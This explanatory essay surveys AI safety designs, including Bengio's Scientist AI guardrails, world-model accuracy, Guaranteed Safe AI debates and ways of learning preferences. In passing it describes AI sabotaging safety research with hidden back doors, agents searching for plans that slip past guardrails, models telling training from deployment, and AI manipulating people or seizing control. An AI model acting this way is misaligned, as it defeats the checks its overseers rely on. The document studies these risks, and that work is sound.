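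The third use is to help researchers find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and, if so, how to build one. An untrustworthy AI system could sabotage that work by proposing code with a hidden back door.

People express their preferences through the questions they ask, their definition of harm, and the level of risk they accept. None of these affects the predictor's training objective, so a town can lower its acceptable risk from 1% to 0.5% without retraining anything.

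Defining harm is the hardest of the three. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues leave the definition to people, who can write it in ordinary language. They concede that a definition able to withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but argue that the definition doesn't have to be perfect here, because only the guardrail uses it and the predictor is never trained to satisfy it. This is a fair answer for the predictor, but a capable agent behind the guardrail would search for plans that pass, which would put the definition under optimization pressure again.

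### A cautious estimate of harm

An average over theories can hide a serious risk. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for an upper limit on the probability of harm that would hold even though nobody knows which theory is true.

Suppose the town is considering a new release schedule, with its usual limit of 0.5% on the probability of a flood. There are two theories about the hills above the reservoir:

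| Theory | Posterior | Flood risk | Posterior × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ground absorbs most of the rain | 95% | 0.1% | 0.00095 |
| A layer of clay sends the rain into the river | 5% | 6% | **0.003** |

The average risk is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 6% = 0.395%, so a guardrail that uses averages approves the schedule. The cautious rule finds the theory with the largest product of posterior and risk, and then uses that theory's risk. Writing $h(\tau)$ for the risk according to theory $\tau$, the cautious theory is

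$$\tilde{\tau} = \arg\max_\tau \; P(\tau \mid D) \, h(\tau)$$

Here it is the clay theory, which puts the risk at 6%, so the guardrail rejects the schedule.

The average is correct across many towns with the same evidence, about 0.4% of which would flood. But this town has only one set of hills. If there is clay under them and the town keeps the schedule for ten winters, the chance of at least one flood is 46%.

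The cautious rule weights the harm each theory predicts by that theory's posterior probability. A theory on which the schedule is certain to cause a flood, but which has a posterior of only 0.01%, would score 0.0001, lower than both of the others. In OAA's credal sets, every distribution counts in full, so people have to decide which ones to include. Under the cautious rule, much of that selection comes from the evidence, which lowers the posteriors of theories that fit it poorly.

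The rule gives a guarantee if the observations are independent draws from the same source. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory. Because $\tilde{\tau}$ has the largest product, $P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h(\tau^*)$ can't be larger than $P(\tilde{\tau} \mid D)\,h(\tilde{\tau})$, and therefore

$$h(\tau^*) \le \frac{P(\tilde{\tau} \mid D)}{P(\tau^* \mid D)} \, h(\tilde{\tau})$$

As data accumulate, the posterior of the true theory approaches 1 and eventually exceeds that of every other theory. From then on, the fraction is at most 1, so the true risk is no higher than the cautious theory's estimate.

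The proof assumes that the true theory is one of the candidates and has a prior probability above zero. It also doesn't establish how much data the guarantee requires, so a town with 40 years of records can't tell whether it has enough.

### When the data are not independent

Real observations are rarely independent. Today's water level depends on yesterday's, and an agent's own actions affect what it sees next. The posterior of the true theory may then never approach 1, but it is unlikely to collapse. With a probability of at least $1 - \delta$, it never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. This gives a weaker limit:

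$$h(\tau^*) \le \frac{\max_\tau \, P(\tau \mid D) \, h(\tau)}{\delta \, P(\tau^*)}$$

If the town gives each theory a prior of 50% and wants 95% confidence ($\delta$ = 0.05), the limit is 0.003 / 0.025 = 12%, twice the clay theory's figure. If the true theory had a prior of 0.1%, the formula would give 60, which sets no limit because a probability can't be above 1.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a more useful version, which ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and the theories above it. The limit is the highest risk that any of the remaining theories gives. The probability that this limit holds at all times is at least $1 - \delta$, provided that $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta P(\tau^*)$. For the town, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.025. The clay theory has 5% of the total weight, so it remains and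 the limit is 6%.

This version can also help with tampering of the kind ARC described in its SmartVault example. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the sensors *record* harm. The two fit the data equally well until somebody tampers with the sensors, so collecting more data before then can't show that the first is right. But if $\alpha$ is small enough, both theories stay in the set, and the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering if the first theory counts tampering itself as harm.

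### The exploding slot machine

The 2024 paper tests these rules on a simulated slot machine, which researchers call a *bandit*. It has ten levers, each with a random set of up to ten features that the agent can see. A lever's average payout is the number of its features that are on a hidden list, and each pull adds random noise. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all start with the same prior.

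The agent can pull up to 25 times and favours the levers from which it expects the most reward. But if a reward is above a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. The researchers set the threshold at roughly the average reward from the best lever in a typical game, so seeking reward conflicts with safety. A guardrail forbids any lever whose estimated risk of explosion is above a limit $C$. If it forbids all ten levers, the game also ends.

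Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 games and compared several guardrails:

| How the guardrail estimates risk | Result |
|---|---|
| It knows the true theory | Almost no explosions if $C$ is low, many if $C$ is 10% |
| Average over theories | No explosions if $C$ is low, frequent ones if it is higher |
| Single cautious theory | Very cautious, much like a set with low $\alpha$ |
| Cautious set, $\alpha$ near 0 | Forbids almost every lever, so few explosions and little reward |
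| Cautious set, middling $\alpha$ | Similar to the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Cautious set, $\alpha$ near 1 | Rarely forbids a lever, so frequent explosions |

Even with perfect knowledge, explosions still happened when $C$ was 10%, because small risks add up. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. People who set a limit for each action therefore have to consider how many actions the agent will take.

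The experiment doesn't show that the cautious guardrail works better than averaging over the theories. In this game, 95% confidence requires an $\alpha$ below 0.05 / 1,024, or about 0.00005, which is so close to zero that the guardrail forbids nearly everything. With a high $\alpha$, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of levers whose true risk was 50%. The conditions were also unusually easy, since the true theory was always among the candidates and there were few enough candidates to compute the posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could show the agent which actions are harmless.

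### Can anyone compute the posterior?

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for realistic theories. Estimating how likely the grass is to be wet if it has rained is easy, but working backwards from wet grass to rain is harder because the system has to consider snow, sprinklers and every other possible cause. Thirty unknown yes-or-no facts have more than a billion possible combinations.

Bengio and colleagues would train a network to approximate the answer, so most of the computation happens once, in advance. The training objective has a single best solution, the correct probability, and more computing power should bring the network closer to it. They contrast this with current language models, which have shown more deceptive behavior as they have grown. But this result applies only in the limit of unlimited computing power. As of 2025, the methods they hoped to use had worked only for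 short theories within a single field.

A network can also miss a good theory altogether. Bengio and his colleagues compare the search for theories to finding all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. As a partial remedy, they would give the system every theory scientists have already proposed, but this wouldn't help with a danger nobody has thought of.

The guardrail can allow for smaller errors by adding a margin to the estimated risk. If the network estimates a 0.3% risk of a flood and could be off by as much as 0.3 percentage points, the guardrail can treat the risk as 0.6% and reject the plan. This depends on a reliable estimate of the error. The 2024 paper leaves open how to stop an agent from learning where the risk estimates are wrong.

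The 2026 paper assumes that the network gets close to the posterior on the questions people ask. It also measures safety by the posterior, which can be wrong. If the data contain no sign of the clay, even a perfectly honest predictor will approve the schedule.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can affect the event it describes. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if the published forecast is 2%. If the published forecast is 90%, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance of failure rises to 90%. Either forecast would be correct once it is public, so a system optimized only for accuracy could publish either one, and its choice would largely determine whether the bank fails.

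Researchers knew this problem from earlier work on *oracles*, AI systems that only answer questions. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), by Armstrong and O'Rorke, points out that even a perfectly contained oracle affects the world through its answers. In one of the paper's designs, the oracle can choose only from a short list of answers that people believe to be safe.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. The forecast for the bank is then 2%. Reservoir operators often need this kind of forecast, because they want to know whether there will be a flood if they do nothing. A second copy of the system would judge whether publishing the answer could do harm.

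The 2026 paper treats publication as an action with consequences of its own. A forecast $q$ is consistent if it is still right after people have read it:

$$q = P(\text{event} \mid \text{people read the forecast } q)$$

The bank example has two consistent forecasts. Other cases can have none, such as when operators respond to any serious flood warning by making a flood unlikely. A separate program selects the forecast to publish. If several are consistent, it can select the safest, and if none are, it selects one that is close to consistent.

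This solution is reasonable, but choosing between the two forecasts about the bank determines what happens to it. Bengio and colleagues want that choice to follow explicit rules that people can inspect, so people's preferences also enter through those rules.

### Goals that nobody intended

The network might still acquire a goal during training. For example, it might come to seek long-run accuracy, which it could improve by making the world more predictable. The 2025 paper offers several safeguards. The system trains on a fixed dataset, so nothing it does to the world can improve its score. It keeps no memory between questions. A theory with a hidden agenda also gets a lower prior, because describing the agenda takes extra bits. This last safeguard applies only to the theories, and the network that evaluates them could go wrong in other ways.

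The 2026 paper turns the first safeguard into a stricter rule called *consequence invariance*, which few AI developers would find easy to follow. Developers may never reward or select a predictor because of what happens after they release it. They couldn't even choose between two versions by checking which one's published forecasts came true, though they could add the outcomes to the data for a later training run.

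Bengio and colleagues then prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm too far even behind its guardrail:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

If all possible predictors are grouped by how well they score in training, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ is one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

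They argue that the first number is tiny because a difficult, harmful plan requires many wrong answers that fit together. If a plan needed 40 false "this is safe" answers, and a random predictor had an even chance of giving each one, only about one such predictor in a trillion would give all 40. The second number should be small because nothing in the training rewards progress towards the harm.

The weak point is that a network's answers are not independent. One internal feature that understates danger could produce all 40 errors at once, much as Drexler's critics can all miss the same flaw. The formula accounts for this, since $C_{\text{bad}}$ would then be large, but nobody has measured either number for a real system.

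Consequence invariance also has gaps. In an example from the paper, a number drifts up or down at random, and the published forecasts can influence its direction. A consequence-invariant predictor has to treat up and down alike, so it can't steer the number towards +5, but it could still steer it towards zero because that favours neither direction.

A predictor without goals can still give a dangerous answer. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that if someone asks the predictor how to cure cancer, the steps it lists might include building an AI agent to do it. Bengio and colleagues would have the guardrail withhold such an answer, which works if the guardrail recognizes the danger. Their proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build around the predictor. A short program could turn the predictor into an agent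 by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next.

### What LawZero has produced

Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). LawZero has since received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing power for training and evaluating the core components.

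So far the results are mostly theoretical, and the main one is the 2026 safety case. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the safety case's assumptions. In late November, LawZero's research page didn't list a trained Scientist AI.

The page includes one set of experiments, on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. LawZero's researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by switching some of it off or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and they could learn from examples in the prompt to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Developers sometimes switch off some activity during training and add noise when running a finished model, so a model might be able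 to tell whether it is being trained. That would matter for any system that behaves well only in training, but the experiments are not evidence about whether Scientist AI would work.

LawZero has also become more ambitious. In an interview with Wiblin, recorded in April 2026 for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio argued that the honest predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the method is technically sound, and fear that it will arrive too late because the leading models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. Delay is a particular problem for the guardrail, which Bengio says must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. The 2026 design also rules out starting from an existing language model, except in experiments. A guardrail adapted from such a model could be ready much sooner, but it would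 lack the training that the safety case depends on.

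## How accurate the world model has to be

Scientist AI, like every design before it, works only if its predictions are accurate enough to identify the best plan. The town's model can be very wrong about trout and still lead to the best release schedule. But if it puts plan B's flood risk at 3.9% instead of 5%, the town picks the worst of its three plans. The model has to be right about the plan the planner chooses, which is harder than being right on average, because the planner tends to choose plans that the model overrates.

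### Why the winning plan looks better than it is

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that are in fact equally good. The model's estimates are off by random amounts, which average zero and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The planner takes the plan with the highest estimate. Since the plans don't really differ, the winner is just the one with the luckiest error, and the expected size of that error is

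$$\mathbb{E}\,[\max(e_1, \dots, e_{1000})] \approx 3.2$$

If one standard deviation is 10 points of the reservoir's score, a schedule that is really worth 90 will look as if it were worth about 122. The model has no bias towards optimism. The bias comes from picking the maximum, and it grows with the number of plans:

| Plans compared | How much better the winner looks than it is |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
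| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

This kind of error makes the chosen plan turn out worse than predicted, but it isn't dangerous, and searching longer still helps. If the plans also differ in true value, again with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 1,000 will seem 4.6 better than an average plan but actually be 2.3 better.

Rare, large errors are much worse. Say the model has a gap that makes one plan in 10,000 look 20 points better than it is, on the same scale. A planner that evaluates 10 plans has a 0.1% chance of finding one of these. With 1,000 plans the chance is about 10%, and with 100,000 it is close to certain. The planner will then choose the flawed plan, because no real advantage is as large as 20 points, so a longer search makes the result worse. Engineers who tested the model on 100 random plans would have a 99% chance of missing the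 gap.

### A planner that searched for too long

This happens in practice. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studies planners that use learned world models in simulated tasks. In one task, Wall, an agent has to go through a door to reach a goal in the next room. The planner refines batches of 300 action sequences for 30 rounds. After every round, the researchers tried the current plan in the simulated task to see whether it worked.

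The plans succeeded on 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the model predicted that they were getting steadily better.

The researchers traced the failures to a mistake in the training data. For each unit of action, the agent moved two units in the pictures but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both, so it predicted only half the true change in the agent's position. Its error on ordinary test data looked normal, but the planner found plans with oversized actions that the model predicted would end exactly at the goal. When the researchers retrained the model on corrected positions, success rose to 82%.

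Failed plans were nearly impossible to identify from their predicted outcomes. The model's own rating separated them from successful plans with an AUROC of 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing, and the best of several standard tests for unfamiliar inputs reached only 0.56. Nearly all the failed plans had a predicted ending that looked like a real image from the training data. This is a problem for any design in which people approve a plan by watching its predicted future, as in ReQueST.

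Tian and colleagues found a repair that raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% without correcting the data. A small network estimates how much movement would lead from each predicted state to the next, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't add up to that movement. Another remedy, penalising plans whose predicted outcomes differed across five versions of the model, reached only 61%, probably because all five had been trained on the same faulty positions. Credal sets have the same limitation, since they protect people only if at least one model in the set predicts the plan's outcome correctly.

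Seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner ended up failing between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved in an earlier round, and the other six failed at most 8%. Replanning also helped. When the planner stopped each search after 10 rounds and the agent could make a second plan, the agent succeeded on 88% of the Wall problems even without the repair. This is encouraging for robots that can try again, but not for cases where the first action can't be undone, such as a town opening the gates.

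Developers can also retrain the world model on the planner's own plans. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) suggests this because planners push a model into situations that were rare or absent in its training data. The method requires finding out what those plans would actually lead to. This is easy and harmless in a simulated maze, but for a flood or an epidemic it would mean causing the disaster in order to learn from it.

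### How errors add up over time

A long plan gives the model more chances to be wrong. Under the $(1-\epsilon)^n$ bound from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a chance of error ($\epsilon$) of 0.1% per step leaves only 37% assurance after 1,000 steps:

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

Assurance of 99% over the same 1,000 steps would require an $\epsilon$ of about 0.001%, a hundred times smaller. A thousand steps is nearly three years for a reservoir with one decision a day, but less than two minutes for a car with ten decisions a second.

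The bound is pessimistic in treating any single error as a failure, since many systems can recover from one. But engineers will usually measure $\epsilon$ on ordinary plans, and the error rate may be higher on the unusual plan that a long search selects.

How fast an error grows also depends on the system the model describes. A one-centimetre error in the water level becomes 1.3 metres after 100 steps if each step magnifies errors by 5%, but almost disappears if each step shrinks them by 5%. Two models with the same accuracy over one step can therefore differ greatly in how well they predict next month.

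Designers can reduce the problem by replacing one long prediction with many short ones, which are usually more accurate. Nora Ammann, who now runs ARIA's programme, describes one such design in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). A capable controller does the work, and a cautious backup is ready to take over. The verifier only has to prove, a couple of steps ahead, that the backup could still bring the system back to safety, rather than that the capable controller will be safe all year. The model still has to be right about what the backup can recover from.

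### What learned models leave out

A model can predict very well without having learned how the world works. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. They simulated many solar systems with Newton's laws and recorded each planet's position at regular intervals, in sequences of 1,000 observations. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next positions. Its predictions were accurate, even for solar systems it had not seen.

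Next, they trained the same network a little further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have learned to predict these forces easily, but this one predicted them poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. The network seemed to have learned a collection of shortcuts instead of one law.

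A lack of data does not obviously explain the failure. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which examines its causes, reports that the test used a network the size of GPT-2 and up to 20 billion tokens (the units of data such networks train on).

Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test. They give every true state of a small world a random label, 0 or 1, train the network on a few examples, and check how it labels the rest. They repeat this with many random labelings. If the network has learned the world's states, it should give the same label to two histories that lead to the same state, and often give different labels to histories that lead to different states.

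One of these worlds is a row of positions. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* compares moving along it to a frog hopping along lily pads and calling out "left", "right" or "stay". Networks given only the calls did well with two or three pads and worse as the researchers added more. In the board game Othello, the networks tended to treat two boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves, even when the pieces were in different places.

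The Othello result matters most for safety. The network had kept what it needed for its task and merged situations that differ in other ways. Wang, Zhang and colleagues' survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models*, similarly distinguishes information sufficient for a task from information sufficient for safety. Two situations can have the same expected reward even if someone is standing behind a door in only one of them. In the survey's example, a robot's model loses track of an obstacle that is out of view and predicts a clear path. The planner chooses that path, and by the time the robot sees the obstacle, it can't stop.

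These experiments show that developers can't infer from a model's good predictions that it will be right about actions missing from its data. The networks were fairly small and each was trained on a single task, so the results may not apply to the largest models. The results are also consistent with the proof that an agent able to pursue many different goals must have learned an accurate model, because a network that only predicts orbits can do so without one.

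*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a hypothetical warehouse delivery robot that trains mostly in the main corridor, then discovers a shortcut it has hardly ever used. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because its training data doesn't show the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange proposes that a verifier mark such routes as uncertified. He also points to a method that retains all models that fit the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under every one of them. So far, the method works mainly in small environments and needs a lot of data.

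### What each design needs from its model

The proposals ask for different kinds of accuracy, and each has its own protection against errors.

| Proposal | What the model has to get right | Protection if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | The outcome of the chosen plan, and simulated scenes clear enough to rate | Replanning, and people who notice impossible scenes |
| LeCun's architecture | The outcome, in a representation that includes whatever the guardrails are about | Replanning after each action |
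| Drexler's open agency | At least one critic's prediction about a bad plan | Other critics, and managers who revise the plan |
| OAA and Guaranteed Safe AI | A range of predictions that includes the truth | Monitors, backups and time limits |
| Scientist AI | At least one plausible theory that predicts the harm | A cautious estimate of risk |

ReQueST and LeCun's architecture need a correct prediction. The other designs can tolerate many wrong predictions as long as some critic, distribution or theory gives the right warning. This is an advantage, but it leaves open how anyone would know that one of them will give that warning. OAA and Guaranteed Safe AI rely on people to write a broad enough model, and critics have doubted that people can.

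### Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds against formal models

Andrew Dickson argues that people lack both the rules and the data for such a model. Biologists are far from having a complete set of rules. He thinks scientists would have to simulate a whole body for years to predict precisely whether a new virus would harm someone. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Society is even harder to model. To prove that a chatbot's answer won't spread misinformation, modellers would have to know who will read it, where they will repost it and how other people will interpret it.

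Even with perfect rules, a simulation needs data about the initial state of what it simulates. Dickson cites a Google project that mapped a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that no one can work out from physics alone whether a molecule is toxic, since this depends on facts about human cells that scientists have to measure. Dickson complains that they concede this in a footnote, when collecting such data is often the hardest part of the work.

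Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, declined to co-author the framework. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that a proof about a world model only replaces the problem of convincing people that the AI system is safe with that of convincing them that the model matches reality, which may be no easier. He would rather have researchers work directly on what could go wrong and why.

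### Ammann's reply

Ammann replies that a model can be right without being exact. A prediction that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be correct even though nobody knows what the temperature will be. The aim is a *sound over-approximation*, a model that allows for everything that could happen and probably for some things that couldn't. It also doesn't need complete data about the starting point, because it can allow for a range of starting points.

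She applies this to Dickson's virus. To guarantee that it can't infect people, scientists would check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, in a patch about 100 nanometres in radius, to see whether any pair could let the virus in. If none could, the virus is harmless to people whatever happens in the other 36 trillion cells, so scientists wouldn't have to simulate a body.

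This is a good answer to the claim that only a full simulation would be enough, although scientists would still need to model all those pairs reliably. The check also covers just one kind of harm, so a stretch of DNA that codes for a poison, or for a virus that kills wheat, could pass it.

She responds to Hatfield-Dodds's argument with the framework's own answer, that a formal model at least makes explicit the assumptions any approach needs. Their positions on this point are closer than they seem, because listing what could go wrong, as he recommends, also means writing down assumptions, and a team building a world model would have to start with much the same list. They disagree about how much a proof adds after that.

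Ammann would also begin with narrow fields that people understand well, such as power grids and supply chains. She doesn't think the method suits chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. To show that a simple model can be good enough, she mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between ball and rubber was the hardest part to model, but representing it with three imaginary springs was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. However, the spring model had no proven limit on its error, and a mistake only meant that the robot lost a point.

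Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can seize control only if it can make complicated plans that work, which would require the world to be predictable enough for good models to exist. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the system's model might be one that no person can read. The system also needs to predict only the path it takes, while a verifier has to cover every path.

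In a comment on the reply, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that such over-approximations could be both sound and useful. He supports monitoring systems while they run, but thinks this would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. That conclusion goes too far, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and a monitor can check some of them. His objection to the word "guaranteed" is stronger. Another commenter, who works on the approach, agreed that the word is misleading because the approach is one layer of protection among several.

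He also asked for a demonstration, and offered to bet that nobody would produce a formally verified design for an unpickable mechanical lock by the end of 2026. A lock is a fair test because it is a small physical object that an adversary tries to defeat. A defender of the framework replied in early 2025 that it was less than a year old and that funded projects would test it. ARIA has since dropped the part of its programme that would have applied the method to physical systems, so the critic's main challenge remains unanswered.

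### Software flaws nobody knows about

Unknown software flaws are hard for any world model to handle because nobody can list them. The model can still allow for them by assuming that an unverified program might do anything. This assumption is sound but nearly useless. If such a program runs the reservoir's gates, the model has to allow for the gates opening at any time, and no release schedule can pass.

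Engineers can shrink the range by proving what the program does, which has become much more practical. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reported that AI systems could write code together with a proof of its correctness for 82% of test problems in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The zlib proof in Lean followed in 2026.

The proof covers only the program. Dickson's example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers verified that software bugs wouldn't make it fail, but according to an analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions. The rest comes from things like engines, dust and radio links.

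How much a model has to cover beyond software depends on who might attack the system. Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the framework, thinks weak models are often enough against ordinary people, but that a powerful AI system will look for weaknesses in the model. A proof about the software is enough if attackers can only send data through the intended connections, but the model needs to include the chip's physics if they can heat the chip or tamper with its power supply. Proofs can therefore solve the problem of unknown flaws, as long as designers can also limit what an attacker can reach.

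### People as a set of possible behaviors

People are harder to model because nobody can prove what they will do. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of human behavior that is both readable and very accurate, and note that such a model would amount to a generally intelligent AI. They suggest assigning each person a set of possible behaviors, without probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for every combination of those behaviors.

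For some tasks, it works well for the world model to cover a set of possible human behaviors instead of predicting exactly what people will do. A self-driving car, for example, can allow for anyone stepping into its path. This is harder when people can cause the harm themselves. A set that covers everything people might do includes a floodgate operator who opens the gates out of spite, and then no policy can guarantee that the town won't flood. The designers have to either exclude that operator, which means making an assumption about psychology, or require only that the AI system doesn't make such behavior more likely, which takes a model of how the system influences people.

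A commenter asked Ammann for a sound over-approximation of human psychology that would stop an AI system from exploiting it. Another reader tried to construct one from her post, assuming that no message shorter than $N$ bits can manipulate anyone. Under that assumption, if each use of the system reveals at most one bit, for example because it can only give the single correct answer or decline, people are safe for up to $N$ uses.

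The same reader then listed the problems. Nobody knows a safe value for $N$, and a thousand bits in a minute may be more dangerous than a thousand over a year. The system could leak further bits through its response time or power use. It could also affect people's minds by changing their surroundings, for instance with a drug, so separate proofs would have to cover those effects. Even a small allowance of 20 one-bit answers can distinguish about a million messages. The proposal is sound only if its assumption about $N$ is true, and testing that assumption would expose people to the danger.

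### What a wide enough range costs

The price of caution is that safe and useful plans fail the check, and this gets worse as a system acquires more parts. Suppose the reservoir depends on 20 gates, pumps and sensors, each with a true 0.01% chance of causing a flood this winter. Together they add about 0.2%, well within the town's limit of 0.5%. But the engineers can only justify a range of up to 0.05% for each part. The verifier has to add up the worst cases:

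$$20 \times 0.05\% = 1\%$$

That is twice the limit, so the town has to reject a plan that is actually safe. It can get the plan approved by testing the parts to narrow the ranges, but it can't do that for risks no one can measure.

The same thing happens with DNA. Ammann acknowledges that her test for viruses would also rule out some helpful gene therapies, since these have to enter human cells too. Omohundro would avoid modelling biology altogether by restricting DNA synthesis machines to a list of sequences that a safety board has approved. This needs almost no world model and leaves an AI system very little to exploit. But a researcher with a new vaccine would have to wait for the board's approval, and the board would again have to judge the biology without a proof.

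One commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work could meet such strict conditions. The closest thing to an answer is davidad's later estimate that tasks with a single provably best solution produce 5% to 12% of GDP. Hatfield-Dodds had complained that advocates describe narrow, well-understood fields when they argue that the method is feasible, but the dangers of general-purpose AI when they argue that it is necessary. If davidad's figure is about right, most of what people want from AI lies outside the fields where a useful plan could still pass a check against a sound model.

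## How people's preferences reach the planner

Even a perfect world model could not settle which release schedule the town should choose, because that also depends on what people want. The planner can get this information in several ways, which require different things from people and tend to fail differently.

### Five sources of preferences

| Source | What people have to know | How it tends to fail |
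|---|---|---|
| A written score | How much of one good thing they would give up for another | The score omits something or gets a trade-off wrong |
| Limits on harm | What must not happen, and how much risk of it they accept | Nobody thought of a harm, or no plan meets every limit |
| Ratings of examples | Whether an outcome is good when they see it | People misjudge what they see, or the planner meets cases unlike the rated ones |
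| Instructions in ordinary language | Roughly what they want | A model reads the words differently from the people who wrote them |
| Inference from behavior | Nothing they have to put into words | The system mistakes an error for a preference |

Anyone who writes a score has to settle the trade-offs in advance, as the townspeople did when they set the penalty for a flood at 1,000. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, add that a sum of step-by-step rewards handles promises poorly. If the operators promised the farmers in March that they would release water in July, the reward in July can reflect the promise only if the designers included it in the description of the state.

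With limits, people don't have to say how much water would make up for a flood, but somebody still has to choose a number. Ammann's thesis for ARIA mentions a limit that may be easier to agree on, a cap on how much the AI system can raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. If the flood risk without the system is 2%, people might let the system raise it to 2.1%. They wouldn't have to decide whether 2% is acceptable, but the limit wouldn't require the system to reduce that risk either.

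People who rate outcomes only have to recognize a good one, but in the SmartVault they couldn't. Raters also usually answer a narrow question, such as how well a reply follows its instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect the scores to be a reasonable guide to that question but a poor one in other contexts.

People can state preferences most easily in ordinary language, but vague wording can hide disagreements. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had AI agents draft rules for swarms of AI systems on behalf of simulated people. In each of 1,000 discussions, the agents agreed at the earliest possible round. Lasting disagreements appeared only when the agents had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities.

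A system that infers preferences from behavior needs a theory of how people choose. The usual one assumes that people tend to pick what is best for them but sometimes slip:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta \, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\big)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability of choice $c$, and a higher $\beta$ means fewer slips. Suppose an operator opens the gates late every autumn. She may value stored water highly, or she may underestimate autumn storms, and her choices alone don't show which. The formula also allows a third explanation, that she has the opposite standards and tries to do badly by them, because reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and $U$ leaves every probability the same. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result that preferring the simpler explanation doesn't solve this problem. They propose that the system assume people make sensible use of limited time and attention, and so give more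 weight to a decision made after long thought than to a hurried one.

### Assistance games

In an *assistance game*, the machine remains uncertain about the goal and takes that uncertainty into account, instead of inferring a goal and pursuing it as if the inference were certain. The idea goes back to papers from 2014 and 2016, and its supporters see it as a rival to any method in which people state or rate what they want.

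Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as a game with two players, a human and an assistant. At the start, chance draws a situation and a goal, $\theta$, from a known distribution. The human sees $\theta$ and the assistant doesn't. At each step $t$ both of them act, and both receive the same reward. The assistant looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

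$$J = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\,]$$

In this formula, $T$ is the number of steps, $r_t$ is the shared reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ can give later rewards less weight. The reward depends on the situation, both players' actions and the goal. The average covers every goal the human might have. Whenever the human acts, the assistant raises the probability of the goals that would make that action likely. To do this, it needs a *human model*, which predicts what a person with a given goal would do.

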